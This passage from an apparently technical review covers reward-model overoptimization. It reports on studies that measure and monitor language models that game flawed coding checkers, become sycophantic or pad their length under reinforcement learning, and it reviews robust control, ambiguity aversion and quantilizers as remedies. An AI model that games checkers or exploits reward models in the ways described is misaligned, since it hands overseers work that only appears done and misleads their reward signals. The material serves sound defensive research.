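| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

If the apology always gets the top score, best-of-64 would return it 66% of the time on the worst of 100,000 prompts. But the forecast is sensitive to the data. If the second measured probability were three times as high, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 6%, and if it were a third as high, 0.3%. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity.

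Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

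These forecasts extend to more prompts but not to more optimization. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the distribution of prompts, and they kept each model fixed, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model and therefore p. A developer could repeat the calculation at successive checkpoints, but it would still cover only behaviours that someone had already identified.

### Watching for exploits during training

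EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported a way to track rising probabilities in April 2026. It uses importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. A second model writes the opening of a piece of reasoning that tends to lead to an exploit, and the model under test continues from there. Each exploit found this way counts in proportion to

probability of the opening under the tested model / probability under the second model

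If the second model writes an opening 10,000 times as often as the tested model would, an exploit that follows that opening counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits for coding problems whose checkers were deliberately flawed. At the first checkpoint, the true exploit rate was about 3 in 10,000, but the estimate was 3 in a billion. The estimates became roughly accurate only once exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling, and even then some estimates exceeded 100%.

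The trend over the first few checkpoints was more useful than the level. It perfectly separated the six cases where exploitation later exceeded 10% from the ten where it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test was easier than predicting how a single reinforcement learning run will turn out. The experiment also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and program checkers instead of learned reward models.

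### Does fixing known failures help elsewhere?

Developers can add the failures they find to the training data as rejected responses. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs containing such responses and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, Adv-RM could no longer find failures. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual.

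The repair mainly delayed overoptimization. It raised the best gold reward only slightly in the simulation, and it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The whole process took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

Beigi and colleagues measured how much exploitation remained after repair. They retrained a reward model on the hacker's responses and trained a Llama policy against it. For the last column, they instead kept the original reward model and used the auditor to lower the reward for suspicious responses.

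| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Original with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Coding tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, but less than half of the increase in gaming. The hacker had searched for these kinds of exploit, so the result doesn't show whether retraining fixed any others.

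Other experiments in the paper suggest that training an auditor on one flaw also protects against similar flaws. An auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced average length from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as well as one trained on length (162). But the sycophancy auditor reduced gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%.

Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model, then retrained the policy against it, and found benefits on tests they had not used in their search. The share of safe responses rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongReject, two public safety benchmarks. A general safety dataset more than twice as large raised the shares only to 88% and 94%. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%.

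When the search was repeated on the repaired system, 4.3% of attempts found a failure, down from 63.5%. This is weak evidence that few flaws remain, because the repair had trained the system against exactly the failures this search finds. Adv-RM's lack of success after two rounds is weak evidence for the same reason. A developer could get a fairer test by keeping one search method out of the repair and using it only at the end.

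### Does training exploit the same failures?

Searching for responses that fool a reward model sometimes reveals errors that a policy would later exploit in training. According to Zhao and colleagues, near-empty answers like those that fooled their judges also caused policies to collapse during reinforcement learning. A developer who had tried a few empty answers on the judge beforehand would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

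Adv-RM found much worse responses than ordinary training did. Over-trained policies in the simulation often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. This difference is expected, because Adv-RM rewards a policy for responses to which a second reward model gives low scores, while ordinary training rewards only a high score. The search may therefore overstate the harm that training would cause and miss the milder habits that a policy is more likely to learn.

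EleutherAI's search missed early exploits for a different reason. Its openings contained deliberate reasoning about cheating, but at one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the actual exploits followed reasoning that didn't mention cheating. In those cases, the model wrote poor code that happened to pass a flawed checker. Deliberate exploitation became common only later, after training had made exploits more frequent.

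## Robust control and bounded model error

Tests and searches can reveal errors in a reward model, but they can't show that no larger errors remain. Control engineers have the same problem when they design an autopilot or a thermostat from an imperfect mathematical model of the system. Since the late 1970s, robust control has dealt with it by assuming a limit on how wrong the model is and designing a controller to work for every system within that limit.

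### An optimal controller with no safety margin

A controller reads sensors and sends commands that keep a system near a target. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) design estimates the system's state from noisy measurements, then chooses the commands that minimize an average loss according to a model of the system. If the controller can observe the full state, the optimal design has a guaranteed margin: the system stays stable even if commands act at only half the strength the model predicts. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

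Doyle proved this with a small example that has two design settings, the penalty q on deviations from the target and the assumed strength σ of random disturbances. The system becomes unstable if the commands are stronger than modelled by a fraction greater than

1/(f·d), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

An error of 5.6% is enough to cause instability when q = σ = 1, as is an error of 0.09% when q = σ = 1,000. Larger settings can make the margin arbitrarily small. Engineers had often raised q and σ because they believed this made a design less sensitive to error. Doyle concluded that they had to check the margin of each LQG design separately.

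Optimizing a policy against a reward model carries the same risk. In the boiled-egg example, the optimal policy for reward model P always gives the apology.

### Designing for a set of models

Robust control replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, the collection of systems that the design must withstand. A common choice is

true system = nominal model × (1 + w·Δ), with |Δ| ≤ 1

The nominal model is the engineer's best guess. The weight w is the largest relative error the engineer allows for. Δ is an unknown of size at most one, and no value of it counts as more probable than another.

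The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, shows when feedback remains stable. Let T be the factor by which the rest of the loop amplifies a signal between leaving the unknown part and returning to it. If the loop is stable with the nominal model, it is stable for every system in the set as long as

w · T < 1 at every frequency

If the model may be off by 20% and T is 3, the product is 0.6. A disturbance then shrinks to at most 60% of its size on each trip around the loop, so the total over all trips is at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original disturbance. If the model may be off by 40%, the product is 1.2, and some system in the set is unstable.

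Repeated training of a reward model and a policy also forms a loop, because errors in the reward model's scores change which responses the policy produces, and the new responses can expose further errors. If each point of error led to at most 0.6 points of new error in the next round, the total would stay within 2.5 times the original error. But to rely on this limit, a developer would have to know that factor for responses the policy has not yet produced.

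### Where the limit comes from

Engineers estimate the size of the error from experiments, from the gaps between the model's predictions and measurements, and from judgement about how much the components vary. In the lecture notes *Multivariable Robust Control*, Schuster (2023) works through a system whose strength, response time and delay are uncertain, using a nominal model that leaves out the delay. He plots the relative error for 27 combinations of the three quantities and fits a curve w to the largest errors. The curve is 0.2 for slow signals and rises to 2.5 for fast ones, so T has to stay below 5 for slow signals and below 0.4 for fast ones. The controller can therefore correct slow drifts firmly but must respond weakly to rapid changes, where the model is least reliable.

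The curve depends on the range that the engineer chose for each quantity, and data can show that such a range is too narrow. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, connected uncertainty sets with experimental data by asking whether any combination of model error and measurement noise within the assumed limits could have produced the observations. If none could, the data refute the assumptions. The next experiment may still refute assumptions that pass this test, so data give only a lower limit on the size of the model's error.

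Suppose a developer assumes that a reward model is never wrong by more than 2 points and that gold labels are never off by more than 0.5. The gap between score and label should then never exceed 2.5, so a gap of 2.8 would mean that at least one limit is wrong. The developer couldn't tell which from that gap alone, since raising either limit by 0.3 would explain it. And 10,000 gaps below 2 points would not confirm the 2-point limit, because the reward model could still overrate an untested response by 9.

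### An opponent who pays for each distortion

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control to decisions under a doubtful probability model. They imagine an opponent who changes the model's probabilities to make the outcome worse for the decision maker. The opponent pays a price θ for each unit of relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, between the changed probabilities and the original ones. If u is the payoff and E is the average under the original model, the value of a plan is

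−θ · log E[e^(−u/θ)]

The opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(−u/θ), which makes bad outcomes more common. KL-penalized training uses the same kind of weighting to make high-scoring responses more common, and β scales the penalty for doing so.

For a normal payoff with mean m and variance s², the opponent lowers the mean by s²/θ and pays s²/(2θ) to do so. The value is therefore

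m − s²/(2θ)

The decision maker trusts the model when θ is high and is cautious when θ is low. Suppose plan A has a mean payoff of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while plan B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. Plan B has the higher value if θ is above 4, and plan A does if θ is below 4.

If very bad outcomes have heavy tails, the value is minus infinity for every θ, because the opponent can make disasters slightly more common for almost no penalty. Similarly, a policy in Kwa and colleagues' construction can reach a very high score with almost no KL divergence.

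To choose θ, Hansen and Sargent ask how easily the available data could distinguish the opponent's model from the original. The detection error probability is the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong one of the two, when each is equally likely to be true. It is 50% if the data can't separate them at all. For n independent observations of a normal payoff, it equals

Φ(−√n · s/(2θ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The decision maker picks a level such as 10% and sets θ to match it. Less cautious settings would ignore models that are even harder to detect, and more cautious ones would guard against models that the data would probably have ruled out. This table applies the rule to plan B's payoffs.

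| Observations | θ for a 10% detection error | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 4.87 | 4.78 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 4.96 | 5.62 |

With 10 observations the decision maker should choose A, and with 100 the better choice is B.

A developer could apply the same test to reward functions, for example to compare P's scores for the egg responses with an alternative in which the apology is worth 0 instead of 9. With 100 accurate gold labels, the developer has a 37% chance of seeing no apology and having to guess, so the detection error is 18%. By the 10% standard, the developer should guard against the alternative. With 300 labels, the detection error falls to 2.5%. But if the apology made up one sample in a million, the error would still be 49.5% with 10,000 labels. The test also can't exclude any reward function that differs from the scores only on unseen responses, however extreme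 its values, so the developer still needs some limit on how bad those values can be.

### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu and colleagues, whose tighter version of Laidlaw and colleagues' bound came up earlier, define the uncertainty set by correlation. It contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy over the base policy's behaviour, with a fixed mean and variance. They then look for the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable function in the set. If G is the score gain, and all gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

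true gain ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This limit holds because the standardized true reward equals r times the standardized score plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the score. The score part contributes r·G. The remainder can lower the true reward only through the part of the policy change that the score doesn't explain, which has a mean square of χ² − G². In the worst case, the responses that the policy made more common than their scores explain get low rewards. If rewards can take any value, some reward function in the set reaches this limit, so no better guarantee is possible from these facts alone.

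For best-of-N with normally distributed scores, the guaranteed gains compare with those from Theorem 5.1 as follows.

| N | r = 0.6, Theorem 5.1 | r = 0.6, max-min | r = 0.9, Theorem 5.1 | r = 0.9, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.35 | +0.45 |
| 4 | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.59 | +0.72 |
| 8 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.71 | +0.80 |
| 16 | −0.65 | −0.57 | +0.66 | +0.70 |
| 64 | −3.55 | −2.65 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

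The new bound is never worse, but it doesn't allow any more optimization, because both bounds reach zero at the same point, where G = √((1 − r²) · χ²). With r = 0.6, improvement is still guaranteed only up to N = 7. The new bound mainly gives a better estimate of how large the gain or loss could be. For reward model P and best-of-100, it lowers the largest possible loss from 3.05 points to 2.79, just above the actual loss of 2.78.

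### Training against the worst case

Liu and colleagues turned the right-hand side of the bound into a training objective and compared it with the chi-squared penalty in the same five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used. The worst-case columns show the lowest average reward that the set allows, in standard deviations, with the base policy at 0. These columns exclude behaviour that the base policy never showed.

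| Environment | True reward: base policy | True reward: chi-squared | True reward: max-min | Worst case: chi-squared | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −28 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.10 |
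| Grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-min training improved on the base policy in all five environments and had a better worst case than the chi-squared penalty in each. On the true reward, it did worse than the chi-squared penalty in three environments, where it gave up 25% to 35% of the gain. That comparison somewhat favours the chi-squared penalty, because the penalty's strength was tuned using the true reward.

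Max-min's advantage in the other two environments may have little to do with its new objective. Both methods need density ratios, which they estimate with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. When Liu and colleagues trained this classifier more thoroughly for the chi-squared penalty too, its results rose to −11.06 in the pandemic simulator and −48.3 in the glucose simulator, almost the same as with max-min.

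The worst-case figures also show that training did not fully optimize the objective. The base policy has a worst case of exactly 0, and every max-min policy had a lower one. None of these policies was therefore guaranteed to improve on the base policy, although all of them did. The true rewards were evidently much less unfavorable to them than the worst ones in the set.

### Pessimism based on the training comparisons

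The uncertainty set can also come from the comparisons used to train the reward model. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They build a confidence set, a region around the estimated weights that contains the true weights with, say, 95% probability. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case average reward over the weights in that region.

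For a single response, this amounts to subtracting a multiple of u, the uncertainty from the Bayesian last layer, from the response's score. In the earlier example, u was 0.10 for one unit of clarity and 0.71 for one unit of apology. If the clear answer scores 3, the apology scores 4 and the multiple is 3, the pessimistic scores are 2.7 and 1.9, so the clear answer ranks higher.

Zhu and colleagues measure features relative to a reference response, which removes the arbitrary constant in the scores. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the data compare only these two. The first feature never varies, so its weight is unknown and the uncertainty of each score can be arbitrarily large. But the difference between the scores depends only on the second feature, which the data cover. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as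 the reference.

They prove that the regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the data cover the features of the best policy well. No method can improve on this rate in general. They also construct an example with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n. More data may not help if almost all of it concerns responses that are already well understood.

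The guarantee includes a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For rewards between −5 and 5, the constant is about 150, and offsetting it would take 22,500 times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network whose features change during training. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy as a practical approximation to the algorithm.

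That approximation can fail if the comparisons come from other models. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) give an example where the data contain many comparisons involving a good response and very few involving a bad one. If the true rewards differ by 1, the bad response has a 27% chance of winning a single comparison, and the policy may then learn to favour it. They prove that DPO and several related methods, including one with a chi-squared penalty, can lose more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 with at least 10% probability. A penalty based on distance from the base policy doesn't prevent this, because a response can be common under the base policy but rare in the data.

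### One opponent for the whole policy

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* adapts the confidence set to large reward models. Its method, AdvPO, freezes every layer of the reward model except the last and optimizes the policy against the worst last-layer weights in the set, using the same weights for every response.

AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, one with an extra unit of an uncertain feature and the other with a unit less. Separate penalties lower both scores, but a single change in the feature's weight lowers one and raises the other by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. However, AdvPO protects only the average, so individual responses may still be badly overrated.

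AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue and summarization, and evaluated the results using both GPT-4 and human judgements.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
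| Penalty from an ensemble of three smaller models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

For summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses. Good references therefore seem to account for much of the improvement, and pessimism for a smaller part.

### The cost of caution

A large uncertainty set protects against more errors but makes it harder to justify any change to the policy. The guarantee for r = 0.6 stops at N = 7, although the expected true gain keeps rising with N if the scores and true rewards are jointly normal. Like a novelty penalty, pessimism can penalize a good response that is rare in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that preference training can then make an excellent base policy worse, because a good response with few comparisons may lose them by chance. Their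 remedy gradually changes the labels of untrustworthy comparisons until those comparisons stop influencing the policy. Combined with a form of pessimism, it improved on DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

Control engineers reduce unnecessary caution by describing errors more precisely. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) reviews methods for systems with several separate sources of error. Suppose one unknown component affects a second with a gain of 2, and the second affects the first with a gain of 0.1. If each unknown has a size of at most one, a signal going around the loop returns at no more than 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of its original size, so the system is safe. A test that treats the two as a single unknown has to allow for connections between them that don't exist, so it uses the larger gain, 2, and rejects the design.

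Liu and colleagues made a similar refinement by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. Their version earned more true reward than ordinary max-min training in the traffic simulator (−675 versus −750) and the pandemic simulator (−9.90 versus −11.01). Within the smaller set of possible rewards, its worst case was also better than the base policy, by 0.20 and 0.65 standard deviations respectively.

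### Choosing the size of the set

The results depend heavily on r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it when the true correlation is unknown. They trained max-min policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four environments. Only 13 of the 36 combinations beat the base policy. In the traffic simulator, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did. In the glucose simulator, every value up to 0.6 produced a policy worse than the base, with a true reward of −169,300 at r = 0.1. A low r should make training more cautious and keep the policy close to its starting point, so these failures probably come from the training process rather than the objective.

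They say they chose the r with the best worst-case return for their main results. In the grid world, however, they chose r = 0.4, which had the highest true reward but a worse published worst case (−1.37) than r = 0.2 (−0.72). Comparing worst cases across values of r is also questionable, because a higher r means a smaller set and usually a milder worst case.

Liu and colleagues suggest a better way to set r, which is to calculate a confidence interval for the correlation from gold labels and use its lower end. In the earlier example of 200 labels and a measured correlation of 0.75, the lower end is 0.68. With normally distributed scores, the developer could then guarantee an improvement up to N = 10, compared with N = 15 if the correlation were exactly 0.75. This choice of r is not arbitrary, but the interval covers only sampling error.

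### Errors outside the set

A guarantee doesn't cover errors that the set leaves out. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are right, so their confidence sets don't cover a reward model that fails to represent the difference between a valid proof and a convincing fake. AdvPO has the same limitation. Its error bound includes a constant for errors outside the last layer, but the method ignores this constant because it is the same for every response.

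The improvement guaranteed by the feature-based version of max-min training can disappear when a wrong feature list is corrected. When Liu and colleagues added the missing political cost to the list for the pandemic simulator, the worst case fell from 0.65 standard deviations above the base policy to 0.17 below it. In the traffic simulator, replacing speed with commuting time lowered the worst case from 0.20 above to 0.12 below.

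A broader set avoids some of these mistakes but requires more caution. Developers can also restrict how a policy can leave the set, for example by using best-of-N, which picks only among base-policy responses. During reinforcement learning, they can collect gold labels at each checkpoint and retest the assumed error limit. If an error exceeds the limit, the set was too small, and they can stop before the policy moves further.

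## Decisions when the error has no known probability

A developer may suspect that a reward model has a flaw that no test has covered, yet have no basis for saying how likely that is. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk. An insurer with records of thousands of similar houses faces risk, because it can work out how often one burns down. The founder of a new kind of business has no such records and faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. Random holdouts let a developer estimate part of a reward model's error as a risk, but the error on responses that no sample contains remains uncertain in Knight's sense.

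### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and every winning bet pays the same prize.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | red | 1/3 |
| Blue | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Not red | blue or yellow | 2/3 |
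| Not blue | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue, so they pick the known odds both times. Experiments have generally confirmed this for gains, but results for losses are mixed.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than blue. The second implies that blue or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, which requires blue to be more probable than red.

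The pair of choices violates the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some case, changing that shared payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. "Red" and "blue" both lose on yellow. Making both win on yellow turns "red" into "not blue" and "blue" into "not red", and the preference reverses.

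### Three rules

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for a rule that permits Ellsberg's choices, called maxmin expected utility. The decision maker lists a set C of probability distributions and values each option by its worst average payoff:

value = min over P in C of E_P[u]

Here u is the payoff and E_P is the average under P. The four bets on the urn are worth 1/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 of the prize, in the order of the table. These values match what people choose.

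The smooth ambiguity rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) doesn't look only at the worst case. The decision maker assigns weights μ to the distributions and values an option by

E_μ[φ(E_P[u])]

φ is concave, so a bad average counts for more than an equally good one. With φ(v) = −e^(−av), aversion to ambiguity increases with a.

Both rules take for granted that the true distribution is on the list. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. In the most tractable version of their rule, the decision maker considers every distribution p but discounts those far from the listed set Q:

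value = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ · (smallest KL divergence of p from any model in Q) }

With a single listed model, this rule is Hansen and Sargent's from the previous section, with λ in place of θ. As with θ, a smaller λ means more caution. As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin over Q.

To compare the rules, suppose that optimizing against a reward model gains 1 if the model is sound and loses 5 if it is flawed, while keeping the base policy gains nothing. If the chance of a flaw is p, optimizing gains 1 − 6p on average, so it beats keeping the base policy only when p is below about 16.7%. The developer believes p lies between 1% and 30%, so the average could be anywhere from +0.94 to −0.80. The last column shows what would change if the range stopped at 10%. The smooth rule's results are converted back to the payoff scale.

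| Rule | Flaw chance 1% to 30% | Flaw chance 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability, middle of the range | +0.07 | +0.67 |
| Smooth, equal weight on the two ends, a = 1 | −0.27 | +0.63 |
| Maxmin | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Misspecification, λ = 10 | −1.20 | +0.21 |
| Misspecification, λ = 4 | −1.86 | −0.19 |

For the wider range, a developer who settles on 15.5% goes ahead, while one who follows maxmin declines. Under the smooth rule, the decision depends on a, because the value of going ahead turns negative once a exceeds about 0.19. The smooth rule also requires weights on the possible values of p, which a developer facing Knightian uncertainty doesn't have.

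With the narrower range, fear of misspecification changes the decision. Maxmin accepts because the average is still +0.40 even at a 10% chance of a flaw. With λ = 4, the worst case is a 33% chance of a flaw, well outside the range, and the penalty for leaving the range is too small to offset the loss, so the decision is to reject.

This protection doesn't cover outcomes to which every listed model assigns zero probability, because the KL divergence is infinite if p gives any of them positive probability. The rule can only raise the probability it assigns to a disaster that at least one listed model already includes.

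### The Bayesian objections

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their examples, from an earlier version titled *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), involve decisions made in stages.

Suppose a maxmin bettor will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and blue, and wins automatically if it is. In advance, the best plan is to choose blue, because blue and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3. If the ball isn't yellow, updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of blue between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the bettor switches to red, even though both plans paid the same if the ball was yellow.

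This inconsistency can cost money. A bettor who doesn't foresee the switch would pay a small fee for the right to choose later, intending to pick blue. After switching to red, the bettor has paid the fee for a bet on "not blue" that was available for free. A bettor who foresees the switch would rather choose before hearing whether the ball is yellow, and so turns down free information.

Sticking to the original plan by force of will has another odd result. Suppose the prize is 10 and the bettor can pay S in advance to win on yellow as well. If S is 3, paying and then choosing blue is worth 3.67 in the worst case, while not paying and choosing red is worth 3.33. If S is 4, not paying is better. So when the ball turns out not to be yellow, the bettor chooses blue after paying 3 and red after paying nothing, although the remaining choice is identical.

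Not all information causes trouble. In the reward-model case, suppose a free audit detects an existing flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Optimizing only if the audit finds nothing is worth 1 − 2p on average, so its worst case is +0.40. If the audit finds nothing, the highest possible chance of a flaw falls from 30% to 7.9%, and optimizing is still the maxmin choice. The developer would therefore want this audit and would follow its result.

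The maxmin decision also depends on the highest flaw probability the developer includes in the set. Under maxmin, the developer accepts if that limit is 16%, where the worst case is +0.04, but declines if it is 17%, where the worst case is −0.02. Nobody can measure the difference between these two limits when no flaw has been found.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation for the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn problems. In daily life, the person offering a bet often knows more or can shift the odds, so avoiding unknown odds is a sensible habit, and people apply it even to urns where nobody can cheat. This explanation partly supports caution with reward models, because optimization shifts the odds against a developer who estimated p from ordinary responses.

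### The replies

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that paying the fee and then switching is irrational, but defends the bettor who foresees the switch. A theory of ambiguity can fully satisfy any two of three conditions, but not all three: people may hold any attitude to ambiguity, their choices ignore whatever can no longer happen, and they carry out their plans. Savage's theory satisfies the last two by ruling out Ellsberg's choices.

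On this view, the bettor avoids the news because choosing early locks in the preferred plan, not because they dislike information. If the bettor could commit in advance to any plan, including plans that depend on the news, free information could never make things worse. A developer could get some of that commitment by writing down, before an audit, which results would lead to training.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that it is irrational to pick a probability arbitrarily and then act as if it were known. Savage's axioms make beliefs consistent with each other but don't tie them to evidence, so someone could obey every axiom while believing that smoking is harmless.

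The worked case has the same weakness. Its 15.5% is only the midpoint of the range. A developer who thinks in ratios could just as well take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 5.5%, which would raise the expected gain from +0.07 to +0.67.

Gilboa and colleagues describe two common ways to decide when the probability is unknown. One is to keep a default unless there is good reason to leave it, and the other is to plan for the worst case. They don't regard either as perfectly rational. In the worked case, both lead the developer to keep the base policy, because optimizing looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect the two approaches. They start from a ranking that places one option above another only if it does better under every listed model, after allowing for misspecification. Their rule then cautiously settles the cases that this ranking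 leaves open.

In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Their examples remain a good reason to fix a plan in advance when using maxmin, but they don't provide the probability that the reward model is flawed.

### Quantilizers

Some proposals try to limit the damage from a reward model's error without estimating that error. One is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in *Quantilizers* (2016). It picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the base policy's responses. A developer can approximate a 10% quantilizer by sampling 100 responses and choosing at random among the ten that score highest.

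By the density-ratio argument from earlier, no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost that is never negative,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average cost under the base policy

The developer doesn't have to know what harm an answer might do. If the base policy reveals a password in one answer in 100,000, a 10% quantilizer does so in at most one in 10,000, and a 1% quantilizer in at most one in 1,000, even if the reward model gives such answers its highest score.

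In the boiled-egg example, a 10% quantilizer using reward model P returns the apology 10% of the time, exactly the limit. It still raises the average true reward from 5.71 to 7.2, because the rest of the top tenth are clear answers. A 1% quantilizer returns only apologies.

Best-of-10 has the same limit of ten on the density ratio as a 10% quantilizer, but it raises the score less. With normally distributed scores, the quantilizer raises the average by 1.75 standard deviations and best-of-10 by 1.54. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit can achieve a higher expected score than the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, also describes quantilization as optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee.

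Instead of estimating the error, the developer must assume that the base policy's average hidden cost is small. If the base policy does serious harm in 5% of its answers, a 10% quantilizer built on it could do serious harm in half of its own. *When to use quantilization* adds that hidden effects must never be positive. Suppose half of the base policy's responses have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100. The average is zero, but a quantilizer could select only from the harmful half. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, the developer can keep a guarantee only by copying the base policy exactly.

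Repeated decisions weaken the bound. If an agent quantilizes each of five steps separately at q = 10%, a particular sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent.

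### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Quantilizers can make an existing kind of failure more common. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead try to prevent failures that have never happened before. Their agent is an idealized reinforcement learner with a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. At every step, it does the following:

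1. It updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total, such as 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models.
4. It asks a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose the action if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy has a worst case of zero.

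Steps 2 and 3 apply maxmin to a set that the agent derives from its own beliefs. In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance that the agent asks for help falls toward zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

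The safety theorem concerns any event E that is simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The factor c compares it with a near-copy that is identical until E happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the data can't separate the two models, so the copy keeps c times the probability of the true one. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks something else or asks the mentor.

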